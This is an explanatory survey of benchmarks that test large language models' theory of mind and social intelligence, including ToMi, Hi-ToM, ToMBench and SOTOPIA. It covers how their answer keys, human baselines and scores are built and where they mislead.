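# Social intelligence benchmarks for large language models: mental-state questions, social commonsense and goal-driven conversation

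## What these tests measure and how they score a model

A social intelligence benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to measure how well a large language model understands people and deals with them. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Some tasks are short stories followed by a question. In others, the model plays a character and tries to achieve a goal through conversation, such as selling a chair at a good price or persuading a friend to own up to something.

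The idea behind these tests is older than computers. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) compared measuring a mind to surveying a state's mineral wealth, which would strictly require a separate test for each metal. He thought three tests would be enough for ordinary purposes, covering mechanical, abstract and social intelligence. He defined social intelligence as "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", by which he meant acting wisely in dealings with others.

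That definition combines understanding people with dealing with them well, two abilities that need not go together. Someone can understand exactly what others think and feel and still say the wrong thing. A few good habits can also make someone tactful and well liked without much insight into anyone.

### Three families of tests

*SocialEval* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing benchmarks into three families. One comes from clinical tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to oneself and others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. ToMi (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) is an early example that is still common. *Hi-ToM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses longer stories and more deeply nested beliefs, and *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers emotions, desires, hints and lies as well as beliefs.

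Other tests cover social commonsense, the everyday knowledge of why people act, how they react and what others expect of them. *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) consists of multiple-choice questions about ordinary events, such as what Alex will want to do after spilling food all over the floor. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of rules of conduct, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

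The remaining benchmarks give the model a goal and make it act. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has models play characters who each want something out of a conversation. SocialEval gives the model a branching script and has it repeatedly pick the main character's next line.

The mental-state and social commonsense tests deal mostly with the "understand" part of Thorndike's definition, and the goal-driven tests mostly with the "manage" part. This match is only approximate. Sap and colleagues describe the inferences in their questions as close to theory of mind, and ToMBench includes a faux-pas test, where spotting the offence takes some knowledge of manners as well as mental states.

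### From a marble to a percentage

Many belief questions are based on the Sally-Anne task, which the psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave to children in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for her marble when she comes back? To answer correctly, "in the basket", the child has to keep track of what Sally believes instead of reporting where the marble is. According to *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), children can fully master this by the age of four.

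In a false-belief task, someone misses a change, and the test-taker must say what that person wrongly believes. Sally, for example, doesn't see her marble being moved. If she had, the same question would be about a true belief. A sensible test includes true-belief cases too, because otherwise a model could score well by always naming the old hiding place. The order of belief is the number of minds nested in the question. "Where will Sally look?" is first order, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second. Hi-ToM's questions range from zeroth order (where the object really is) to fourth.

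Tests of this sort are static benchmarks, meaning that the texts and questions are fixed and the model's answers don't affect what comes next. They are easy to score, because the makers supply an answer key and a model's accuracy is the share of its answers that match it. Interpreting that accuracy also requires the chance level, the score that random guessing would get. SocialIQA has three options per question, so its chance level is 33.3 per cent. ToMBench mixes four-option and yes-or-no questions, so its chance level lies somewhere between 25 and 50 per cent. A sample question from Hi-ToM offers 15 containers, so a random guess would be right about 7 per cent of the time. A score of 50 per cent can therefore be respectable on one test and close to chance on another. Chen and colleagues caution in their survey that even a high score doesn't show whether the model understood the question,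 because only the chosen option counts.

In an interactive benchmark, the model's words or choices affect what happens next. No answer key can cover a free conversation, so the test needs a conversation partner and a judge. A language model can serve as a simulated partner, which plays the other person, or as a model judge, which scores the conversation in place of a human. SOTOPIA uses both, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. SocialEval needs neither because its writers marked every possible ending in advance as a success or a failure.

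### One missed meeting, three tests

In an invented example, Marta missed Monday's team meeting, where the manager moved the deadline for her report from Friday to Wednesday. Nobody has told her. Leo, who works at the next desk, was at the meeting.

A test of mental-state inference might give the model a short story in which Marta misses a meeting that moves a report's deadline from Friday to Wednesday. A first-order question asks when Marta thinks the report is due, and the correct answer is Friday. A second-order question asks when Leo, who attended the meeting, thinks Marta believes it is due. The answer depends on what the story says about Leo: if he noticed her absence, it is Friday, but if he wrongly thinks she joined by phone, it is Wednesday. The model's answers show whether it distinguishes the real deadline from Marta's belief about it and from Leo's belief about hers. The answer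 key assumes that nobody e-mailed Marta the minutes, and He and colleagues attach a list of such assumptions to every Hi-ToM story. These questions don't test whether the model would notice Marta's mistake unprompted, because they already point to it, or whether it would see any reason to tell her.

For a test of social commonsense, the story continues the next day. At lunch on Tuesday, Marta says cheerfully that she has until Friday. The model is asked which would be the considerate thing for Leo to do: correct her in front of everyone, take her aside after lunch, or leave her to find out. Most people would probably take her aside, and Sap and colleagues settled their answer key by majority vote among crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). The question tests whether the model can recognise a considerate act that someone else has described, but not whether it would have thought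 of that act or what it would say to Marta in private. The answer key is also less reliable than the one for the belief question, because on a team that talks openly about mistakes, with the deadline a day away, plenty of people would just tell her at the table.

A tester could also leave out the answer options, as Forbes and colleagues do, and ask the model to write a rule for the situation, perhaps "It is kind to correct a colleague in private". People would then rate how well the rule fits. A high rating doesn't mean the model will follow the rule itself.

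In the goal-driven version, the model plays Leo, with private instructions to make sure Marta knows about Wednesday without embarrassing her. A simulated partner plays Marta, whose instructions the model cannot see. She might pride herself on never missing anything, or have already promised Wednesday to someone else. The model's success now depends on its wording and timing. It might open with "Don't worry, nobody minded that you weren't there" and cause the worry it was supposed to prevent. Or it might hint so subtly that Marta still thinks the day is Friday. A judge could find either failure in the transcript, but neither could have appeared in the quiz versions.

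No real person is embarrassed in these conversations, though. The simulated Marta has no standing in the office to lose, and her gracious reply is one model's guess at how such a colleague would respond. If a model also scores the exchange, it is guessing how well that simulated conversation went. It is also hard to tell why a model scored low. It may have lost track of what Marta believed, misjudged what would hurt her, or reasoned correctly about both and then phrased the message badly. Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, object to open-ended tests in general because one scenario draws on many abilities at once, so a failure can't be attributed to any one of them. When a model answers correctly about someone's mental state but then acts unsuitably on it, this is called the knowing-acting gap. To detect it, a tester has to compare the model's quiz answers with what it does in the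 conversation.

### Seven benchmarks compared

The seven benchmarks differ in nearly everything that affects how to read a score, including whether anyone has measured how people do on them.

| Benchmark | Year | Source of items | Size | What the model does | Who or what scores it | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2019 | Script that fills story templates | Depends on how many stories the script generates | Answers questions about reality, memory and first- and second-order belief | Answer key | People well above GPT-3 in a 2022 comparison |
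| Hi-ToM, He and colleagues | 2023 | Script that fills story templates; authors checked the output | About 600 questions | Picks a container, at orders zero to four | Answer key that the script computes | None |
| ToMBench, Chen and colleagues | 2024 | Authors, in Chinese; GPT-4 translated into English | 2,860 questions | Picks one of two or four options | Answer key that the authors agreed on | 85.4% averaged by task, 86.1% by ability |
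| SocialIQA, Sap and colleagues | 2019 | Crowd workers | 37,588 questions | Picks one of three options | Answer key from majority vote | 87% on development set, 84% on test set |
| Social Chemistry 101, Forbes and colleagues | 2020 | Crowd workers, starting from online posts, an advice column and short stories | 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations | Writes a rule or an action for a situation | People, who rate relevance and fit; automatic measures | None |
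| SOTOPIA, Zhou and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-4; authors checked and edited | 450 tasks from 90 scenarios | Converses in character towards a private goal | GPT-4 and human raters | 6.15 out of 10 for reaching the goal, on 20 hard tasks only |
| SocialEval, Chen and colleagues | 2025 | Hired screenwriters, in Chinese; GPT-4o translated into English | 153 scripts and 2,493 ability questions | Chooses the next line; picks the line that shows a given ability | Endings marked in advance; answer key | Goal reached in 61.84% of cases in Chinese, 55.16% in English |

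The Hi-ToM paper gives no question count, but its token totals imply 600 questions. It reports 543,968 tokens for each model at 453.3 per prompt, which makes 1,200 prompts, and each model received every question twice with different instructions.

The human baselines need more careful interpretation than they usually get. Twenty graduate students completed ToMBench between them, in Chinese only, and another twenty supplied the SocialEval figures. Scores from students at one educational level are a fair comparison for some purposes, but they don't represent human performance in general. SOTOPIA's baseline is narrower still because it covers only 20 of the 450 tasks, which Zhou and colleagues picked because they were especially hard for GPT-4. On those tasks, people talking to people scored 6.15, while GPT-4 talking to people scored 4.85. This selection favours the humans, so the gap is weak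 evidence of how the two would compare over all 450 tasks. Hi-ToM has no human baseline, so it is unclear how many people could answer its fourth-order questions.

### What a score would have to predict

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. Ecological validity is the degree to which a test's situations and behaviour resemble real life. As a belief question, Marta's story has fairly good construct validity if the test is meant to measure belief tracking, but much weaker construct validity if it is meant to measure social intelligence. Its ecological validity is poor, because people at work don't encounter the problem as a written paragraph followed by a question. The conversation is closer to real life, but it is much harder to say exactly what it measures.

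Recent benchmarks differ on whether to take their material directly from real life. Huang, Zhao and Gao (2025) built *SI-Bench* from real conversations on a Chinese social networking app. They argue that multiple-choice tests lack ecological validity and that scripted simulations miss how people really adapt to one another. Qi and colleagues chose not to take items directly from real life, because a single real situation draws on several abilities at once. They wrote 137 items, each tied to one narrow skill, and had models rank three possible responses from best to worst. Only the full correct order counts, so the chance level is one in six.

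On that test, five leading models of spring 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 75.1 per cent, against 70.4 per cent for 14 Chinese adults. Experts set the correct rankings, so the scores measure agreement with the experts. The models' higher average is evidence of greater social intelligence only if the responses experts prefer are the ones that work on people. In communication, the adults scored higher, with 51.8 per cent against 42.8 for the models. That finding rests on 12 items covering six skills, including multi-turn conversation, which a ranking task can only test indirectly.

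Some evidence suggests that a model's standing on one kind of test does not carry over to another. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat, which matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on several static language tests, did clearly worse at reaching its goal in SOTOPIA's conversations (5.38 against 6.45 out of 10). Those static tests covered language in general, so the comparison bears only indirectly on social tests. In a more relevant comparison from 2025, Huang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored a human expert at explaining the motive behind a message (8.04 to 5.68 out of 10), but the expert wrote better replies (6.40 to 5.94). The margins mean little with only one expert, but the pattern fits Thorndike's distinction between understanding people and managing them.

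Psychologists have also had trouble establishing what tests of social intelligence in people predict. According to an account in the Association for Psychological Science's *History, Her Story*, research on social intelligence from 1920 to the early 1960s largely involved looking for anything that correlated with one popular but ill-conceived test from 1926, and most serious specialists in mental measurement had dismissed it by 1960.

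To be useful, a model's score should at least predict its success on new questions of the same type. A score that also predicted success on the other families of tests would be more useful. A harder standard is whether the score predicts outcomes for real people, such as whether a higher-scoring model is more likely to leave a real person in Marta's position knowing about Wednesday and, by her own account, not embarrassed.

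## Computer-generated false-belief stories: ToMi and Hi-ToM

The Sally-Anne story needs only two people, one object, two hiding places and a departure. A short program can write thousands of versions by putting new names, objects and rooms into a fixed pattern, and it can work out the correct answers from explicit rules instead of relying on anyone's opinion. These stories cost almost nothing to produce, but a model can learn the pattern without learning to follow beliefs. Much of the work on these tests since 2018 has gone into preventing that.

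### From fixed stories to shuffled ones

*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early set of these stories. Later papers call it ToM-bAbI, after bAbI, a set of toy reasoning tasks from Facebook that neural networks of the time could almost solve. In the true-belief stories, Sally is in the kitchen when Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry. In the false-belief stories, Sally leaves before Anne moves it. In the second-order false-belief stories, Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk and leaves too, and Sally then comes back and sees the milk in the pantry. Anne wrongly thinks that Sally still believes it is in the fridge.

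Each story can carry any of four questions, which makes twelve combinations.

| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality: where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order: where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order: where does Anne think that Sally searches for it? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

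Always answering "pantry" to the first-order question is right for two of the three story types, as is always answering "fridge" to the second-order question. The memory and reality questions don't involve beliefs, so a reader who gets those right and guesses the rest in this way scores 83 per cent without following anyone's belief. The sentence order also reveals the story type. The sample stories for the three types have four, five and seven lines, so a network that learned to recognise the type by length could get every answer right.

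All four network designs that Nematzadeh and colleagues tested reached 100 per cent accuracy in their best runs when each story held a single episode. When several episodes were joined together, the best runs fell to between 82 and 94 per cent, and adding irrelevant sentences cut the top scorer's accuracy from 94 to 77 per cent. Shrinking one network's memory from 50 sentences to 10 raised its accuracy on the hardest question from 5.1 to 97.5 per cent, because fewer earlier episodes interfered, not because the network had become better at following beliefs. Nematzadeh and colleagues offered the set only as a diagnostic tool and warned that success on such toy tasks doesn't establish an ability to reason.

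ToMi was an attempt to remove the giveaways. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) describes a program that shuffles the events in each story. The object may move before or after someone leaves, and the person who left may return to the same room or enter another. The program also adds up to two comings and goings by an uninvolved third character, and up to two irrelevant statements about who likes or hates what. It tracks every character's beliefs, uses them to sort the stories into the three types, and discards surplus stories until the types are equally common.

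Le and colleagues also changed the scoring, so that a model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question about it correctly. Under this rule, any fixed set of four answers is right for only one in three of the story types in the table above. Many later papers instead report accuracy on individual questions, which brings back part of the problem. A typical ToMi story has only two containers, so naming one at random gives an even chance of answering a question correctly.

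### The belief-tracking procedure

A program that sorts stories by belief needs a rule for who believes what. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, set out a general procedure, which works roughly as follows. Write B(Nora) for the place where Nora thinks the object is, and B(Nora, Omar) for the place where Nora thinks Omar thinks it is. Longer chains of names work in the same way. For each sentence of the story:

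1. Update the facts, namely who is in which room and where the object really is. Call the object's real place L.
2. List the witnesses: everyone in the room where the event happens. People who have left, or who are in another room, don't count.
3. If the sentence places the object, moves it or brings someone into the room where it is, set B to L for every chain made up entirely of witnesses.
4. Leave all other chains as they were.

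If W is the set of witnesses, B(p₁, …, pₖ) becomes L when p₁, …, pₖ are all in W, and otherwise keeps its old value. The memory answer is the first value of L and the reality answer is the last. A first-order answer is B(p), and a second-order answer is B(p, q).

An invented story in ToMi's style shows the procedure at work. The last four columns hold the four chains.

| Line | Event | In the kitchen | Plum really | B(Nora) | B(Omar) | B(Nora, Omar) | B(Omar, Nora) |
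|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora entered the kitchen. | Nora | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Omar entered the kitchen. | Nora, Omar | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | The plum is in the basket. | Nora, Omar | basket | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| 4 | Nora loves the scarf. | Nora, Omar | basket | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| 5 | Omar exited the kitchen. | Nora | basket | basket | basket | basket | basket |
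| 6 | Nora moved the plum to the box. | Nora | box | box | basket | basket | basket |
| 7 | Nora exited the kitchen. | nobody | box | box | basket | basket | basket |
| 8 | Omar entered the kitchen. | Omar | box | box | box | basket | basket |

At the end, the memory answer is "basket" and the reality answer is "box". Omar will look in the box, because he has just seen the plum there. Nora thinks he will look in the basket, because she wasn't there when he came back. If the story had stopped after line 6, Omar would have had Sally's false belief. If lines 5 and 6 had come in the opposite order, he would have seen the move and all four chains would read "box".

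Line 8 assumes that people who enter a room can see where the object is. Nematzadeh and colleagues made this assumption explicit by treating all containers as transparent. Sclar and colleagues describe ToMi's containers as opaque, but ToMi's program would not work if they were. If a returning character did not see where the object was, no story would contain a second-order false belief, and the program would run forever trying to fill its quota of them.

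The last column shows how little the procedure captures of the way people reason about each other. Omar left Nora alone with the plum in the basket and came back to find it in the box. Under the rule, Omar still thinks that Nora thinks the plum is in the basket, because he never saw her see it anywhere else. A real person in his place would conclude that she had moved it.

### Hi-ToM's liars

Hi-ToM uses longer stories and deeper chains of belief than ToMi. Each story has five characters and one to three chapters, with an average of about 26 lines and seven containers, compared with about nine lines and two containers in ToMi. Five characters and four levels of belief give 5⁴ = 625 chains to track, compared with four in the plum story. Each question has 15 options, so chance accuracy is about 6.7 per cent.

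The characters can also talk after they leave the room, either by making a public claim that everyone hears or by sending a private message to one person. Both kinds of communication are deceptive. They require new rules, which He and colleagues print below each story. Characters see everything that happens in a room until they leave it, and they can infer someone's beliefs only if the two have shared a room or communicated. All characters tend to lie, and lying doesn't change what the liar believes. A listener trusts a speaker who left the room later than the listener did, and everyone knows the order in which people left.

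In the sample story, William leaves the hall first, followed by Jack, Charlotte, Noah and Hannah. The carrot starts in a red basket. Noah moves it to a green envelope after the first three have left, and Hannah returns it to the red basket before she leaves. In the waiting room, Charlotte announces that the carrot is in the green envelope. Hannah then tells her privately that it is in a blue container. Under the rules, William and Jack believe Charlotte, and Charlotte believes Hannah, though the carrot is still in the red basket.

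The question is where Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is. The rules lead to the green envelope, because all five heard the public claim and know that William left before Charlotte. Few people would reach this answer by social instinct, since someone who knew that everybody in the room tended to lie would be unlikely to believe a claim just because the speaker had left last. A correct answer shows that a model can apply rules it has just read, including implausible ones.

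He and colleagues tested GPT-4 in June 2023, and it averaged 59 per cent. It was almost always right about where the object really was, but scored only somewhat above 20 per cent on fourth-order questions. Under a stricter score, which credits an answer only if the model also answered all the lower-order questions about the same story correctly, results fell from near perfect at order zero to near zero at order four. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its average by less than two points.

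GPT-4 often seemed not to follow the full chain of nested beliefs. Its fourth-order answer matched its first-order answer 59.8 per cent of the time, although the two correct answers were the same in only 22.2 per cent of cases.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, overall accuracy had risen to 69 per cent for GPT-4o and 70 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, according to Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*. The steep fall by order had also largely gone by 2026, when Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, tested four newer models on 400 selected Hi-ToM questions, 80 at each order. These are their results with a prompt to reason step by step, in per cent:

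| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 88.75 | 60 | 68.75 | 71.25 | 77.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 85 | 83.75 | 92.25 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 95 | 88.75 | 83.75 | 85 | 90.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100 | 93.75 | 65 | 62.5 | 58.75 | 76 |

GPT-5.4 did worst at order two, which is odd if each extra level makes a question harder. With only 80 questions per order, a gap of a few points could easily be chance, but the rise from 60 to 71 per cent suggests that something other than depth affects difficulty.

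Later models appear to do no better. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported 80.3 per cent for GPT-6 Sol and 79.8 for Claude Opus 5.5 on the full set, also with step-by-step prompts. Gemini 3 Flash got 70.6, nearly 22 points below its score in the earlier study. Inconsistencies in the answer key probably explain part of this. Each question has two copies that should differ only in their instructions, but You and colleagues found that 138 of Hi-ToM's 600 questions have a different answer from their copy. A model that answers both copies alike can therefore match at most 88.5 per cent of the key, so a score of about 80 on the full set is closer to the maximum than it looks. Totals from the two studies are also not comparable, because Lei and colleagues used only a selection of the questions.

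### Handing the bookkeeping to a program

If a few rules produce the answer key, a program that follows the same rules should be able to help a model pass. Sclar and colleagues built such a program, SymbolicToM, which keeps a separate map of the world for every chain of characters, such as what Bob thinks Alice believes. It uses language models to turn each sentence into a plain fact, such as "the celery is in the box", and to remove any earlier facts that the new one contradicts. It then updates only the maps of characters who witnessed the event. For the question "Where does Bob think that Alice will look for the celery?", the program gives the model only the sentences used to build the Bob-Alice map and replaces the question with "Where is the celery?", which the model can answer without reasoning about beliefs.

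With this help, the largest GPT-3 model gained 38 points on ToMi and reached 92 per cent. The method also handled unfamiliar stories better than training did. Sclar and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-3 model on 6,000 ToMi examples, and it answered 98.5 per cent of ordinary ToMi questions correctly. But it scored 51 per cent on stories that joined two false-belief episodes, 68 per cent when a third character took an active part, and 32 per cent when one object passed through four containers, though none of these stories contained a new kind of event. The model had learned the structure of ToMi's stories, which was not apparent from its near-perfect score on the original test. GPT-4, without any such training, scored 58, 62 and 97 per cent on the same three kinds of story, and 100 per cent on all three with the tracker.

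The same work found a flaw in the stories. In one template, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard and an object is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. According to the answer key, Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. 80 per cent of people agreed when the object was a hat moved to a box, but only 20 per cent did when it was an apple moved to a pantry, presumably because pantries are usually in or near kitchens, where Ethan could have seen the move.

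ToMi often doesn't state where a container is, so readers rely on their knowledge of houses. Changing two nouns turned a large majority into a small minority, though the percentages are rough because only 20 crowd workers took part. Sclar and colleagues repaired the stories by adding a sentence such as "The basket is in the front yard" wherever a container's location was unclear. They also corrected some wrong second-order answers, so scores on the original and repaired versions are not interchangeable.

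Later trackers have nearly solved Hi-ToM. Lei and colleagues' program, RecToM, first works out what the outermost character has seen, then what the next character has seen within that view, and so on. With it, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 answered all 400 questions correctly, though GPT-5.4 used about 6,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question instead of 600. GPT-5.4 still scored 100 per cent when it applied the update rules itself instead of leaving them to ordinary code. It evidently had the skills the questions required, but didn't combine them reliably until someone laid out the steps. A Hi-ToM score obtained without such a program therefore partly measures how well a model organises its own work.

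### Small models with high scores

Lu and colleagues asked whether a model needs to reason about beliefs at all to do well on such tests. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between half a billion and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which is small by current standards. The training set had 3,200 questions. Most came from Hi-ToM's own program, and none of those went beyond third order. Some models learned by reinforcement, in which a program rewarded them for correct answers and for writing their reasoning in a set format. Others learned only to reproduce the correct answers.

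On 600 new fourth-order questions, the smallest model's score rose from 24 per cent to 86 per cent when it was trained with rewards, and to 88 per cent when it was trained on answers alone. GPT-4o scored 46 per cent. The training also carried over to ToMi, where a seven-billion-parameter model trained on answers alone improved from 55 to 81 per cent.

The smaller models' responses became less informative as their scores rose. After training with rewards, the model with 1.5 billion parameters improved its Hi-ToM accuracy from 41 to 79 per cent, while its responses became 88 per cent shorter and often only repeated the answer or echoed the prompt. Lu and colleagues call this reasoning collapse and conclude that a model can solve these benchmarks without simulating anyone's mental states step by step.

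Short answers alone don't prove that, since a model can compute something without writing it down. Stronger evidence is that scores rose after training on only a few thousand examples, or 800 in one experiment, with no demonstrations of reasoning. The same program also wrote the fourth-order test questions and most of the training questions, so any regularity the models had learned from third-order questions could well have helped them with fourth-order ones.

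One larger model did seem to learn something more like belief tracking. Lu and colleagues took its written reasoning, removed the conclusion, and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy rose from 31 to 77 per cent. Reasoning from a three-billion-parameter model raised it only to 56 per cent. This difference was not visible in the two models' own Hi-ToM scores, which were close at 84.5 and 81 per cent. None of these tests measured whether such training helps a model deal with people.

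### Stories built to defeat a model

Stories with shuffled sentences still follow a template, so *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), also led by Melanie Sclar, introduced ExploreToM, a program that looks for stories a particular model gets wrong. A language model first proposes a plausible setting, with people, places and objects. The program then tries out sequences of actions from a fixed list. It uses A*, a classic search method, to extend first the unfinished stories that seem most likely to make the target model fail. The program works out the answers from the actions, and a language model can then rewrite the list of events as natural prose.

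ExploreToM's actions also break the simple witness rule. In one story, Brody moves a typewriter into a cardboard box while Lucas secretly watches. Lucas knows where it is and that Brody knows too, but Brody doesn't know that Lucas knows. A single list of witnesses can't represent this, so the procedure must also record who is aware of whom.

This kind of search finds whatever a model is bad at, which isn't necessarily theory of mind. *Explore Theory of Mind* attributes many failures to poor state tracking, meaning that models lose track of where things are. The question in the typewriter story is where Evelyn will look for the typewriter. She has just put it in a plastic storage bin herself, so answering doesn't require reasoning about the secret watcher.

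The questions are also biased. Lu and colleagues found that the correct answer is "yes" for 22 per cent of them and "no" for only 4 per cent. Before any training, their half-billion-parameter model scored 61 per cent, compared with 67 for GPT-4o. After training on answers, the models scored between 90 and 96 per cent on the bare stories and between 70 and 78 on the natural-prose versions. The test therefore stays hard only for models that haven't trained on it. ExploreToM presents this trainability as a benefit, and reports gains of up to 29 points on other theory-of-mind tests from training on its stories.

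You and colleagues traced the problem to how researchers count depth. They call the number of distinct events behind a question its effective order. In the plum story, line 6 determines what Nora thinks and line 3 determines what Nora thinks Omar thinks, so this second-order question also has an effective order of two. If Omar had watched the move, that one event would have determined both beliefs, and the effective order would have been one. Only 2.5 per cent of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions and 6.6 per cent of ExploreToM's second-order location questions have an effective order that matches their nominal order.

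Their own test, HopToM, starts with a structure in which every level depends on a different event, then turns it into a story. Four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5 per cent on first-order questions and 20 per cent on fourth-order questions when they answered directly. When they used built-in reasoning to work through the problem at length first, the fourth-order average rose to 60.5 per cent. The drop that He and colleagues found in 2023 therefore reappears when questions require as many levels of reasoning as their wording implies, but extended reasoning recovers much of the loss.

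### Long deductions and other minds

Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that even a well-made test of this kind leaves out half of theory of mind. In their account, a person first has to notice that someone else's view matters and decide how many levels to consider, then work out what that view is. The first step is already done in a question such as "Where does Jack think Hannah thinks the carrot is?", which leaves only a logic problem.

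To support this, they asked models to name the theory-of-mind order of 100 Hi-ToM questions without answering them. GPT-4o was right 92 per cent of the time, and every time when it could reason first. Its scores were the same with and without the story. A model can find the order by counting the word "thinks" in the question, so the experiment shows that Hi-ToM never tests whether a model notices a false belief the question doesn't mention, but it can't show that GPT-4o would notice one.

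The remaining difficulty may not be just the length of the deduction. You et al. had models write down who saw each event and who knew about it, and let a program derive the answers. On 90 HopToM questions, the program got everything right from correct records but only 73 per cent from the records the models had written. In a separate comparison, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well when they carried out the deduction themselves, while two other models did far worse. For the two stronger models, the main obstacle was correctly recording who had seen what and who was aware of it. This task is closer to ordinary social understanding than Wagner et al. suggest, although the question still specified whose view to consider.

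Yinghui He and colleagues defend the deep questions as part of real life, and quote a line from the sitcom *Friends*: "They don't know that we know they know we know." The line is funny because it is so hard to follow. In a small trial of HopToM, people who could not reread the stories got about 9 per cent of the fourth- and fifth-order questions right. Rereading would surely have helped, but people can't reread a conversation either. If people get through social life with so little of this skill, a model's success on fourth-order questions is better evidence of its ability to work through puzzles than of how it would treat a colleague.

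The lower orders matter far more in daily life, but even at those orders Hi-ToM can't show whether a model that correctly answers questions about a belief also acts on it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) calculates no knowing-acting gap for Hi-ToM because the benchmark has no matching tasks in which a model must use a belief without being asked about it.

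## Wider tests of mental-state inference: ToMBench and FANToM

ToMi and Hi-ToM test only beliefs, almost always about where an object is. In everyday life, people also have to work out what someone wants, whether a compliment is sincere, or why a child who has just won a competition looks miserable. A psychological inventory from 2020 called ATOMS (Abilities in Theory of Mind Space) sorts these skills into seven groups: beliefs, knowledge, desires, intentions, emotions, percepts (what someone can see or hear) and non-literal communication, such as irony. In a 2025 survey of tests for language models, Chen and colleagues found that beliefs had received by far the most attention.

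The story format is a limitation too. People usually learn what others think by talking to them, whereas a story's narrator has already selected what matters. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANTOM*, point out that a narrator may even state that Carlos didn't see the apple move and so doesn't know where it is, in which case the reader doesn't have to infer it. Their benchmark, usually written FANToM, instead asks about belief and knowledge in group conversations. ToMBench, published a year later, uses short stories but covers many more mental states.

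### ToMBench's tasks and abilities

ToMBench comes from a different team, also led by a researcher named Chen. The team took eight tasks from psychology and wrote new questions for each. The human scores come from twenty graduate students.

| Task | What the reader has to work out | Questions | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected outcome | Why someone doesn't feel the usual emotion | 300 | 89.3% |
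| Scalar implicature | What words such as "some" or "almost all" imply about a quantity | 200 | 75.5% |
| Persuasion story | Which argument would win someone over | 100 | 70.0% |
| False belief | What someone wrongly expects about an object's place or a container's contents | 600 | 86.8% |
| Ambiguous story | What people think or intend in a scene with several possible readings | 200 | 95.0% |
| Hinting | What someone means but doesn't say outright | 103 | 97.1% |
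| Strange story | Whether a remark is true, and why the speaker made it | 407 | 89.2% |
| Faux pas | Whether someone has said something tactless by accident | 560 | 80.4% |

The overall human score of 85.4 per cent is the unweighted average of the last column, so the 100 persuasion questions count as much as the 600 false-belief questions.

A second scoring scheme uses ATOMS to sort the questions by the ability they are supposed to draw on. One type of test, or task, can draw on several abilities, as the unexpected outcome task does with two concerning emotion and one concerning belief. ATOMS lists 39 abilities, of which ToMBench keeps 31: seven for emotion, six for belief, six for non-literal communication, and four each for desire, intention and knowledge. Chen and colleagues left out percepts, which they thought required pictures, and some abilities that mixed several groups. The eight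 tasks covered only 19 of the 31, so the researchers wrote another 390 questions for the rest, which include understanding that people can hide their emotions and that two people can want different things.

ToMBench uses no existing test items, because models may have memorised them. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an example of a Sally-Anne test, both produced close copies of the original. The researchers wrote their own stories, taking ideas from posts on sites such as Reddit and Weibo. A second author answered each question without help, the two discussed any disagreement, and a third joined in if they couldn't settle it. The 99.4 per cent agreement was measured after these discussions, so it doesn't show how often people would choose the same answer independently. GPT-4 translated the questions without being given the correct answers, and the researchers checked the translations.

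Writing new questions prevents memorisation only until the questions are public. Other researchers now use ToMBench, and models trained since 2024 may well have its questions in their training data.

### A tactless remark in four questions

In one of the faux-pas stories, Xiao Ming badly wants to win a school writing competition, but he is away on the Friday when the results come out, and his classmate Xiao Hong wins. On Monday she is the first to see him, and she tells him that his composition was "not bad, just a bit regrettable". He is surprised and asks what she means. She says it is nothing and suggests they go to class.

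The model then has to answer four multiple-choice questions:

1. Does anyone say something inappropriate?
2. If so, which sentence is it?
3. Who won the competition?
4. Does Xiao Hong know how much Xiao Ming wanted to win?

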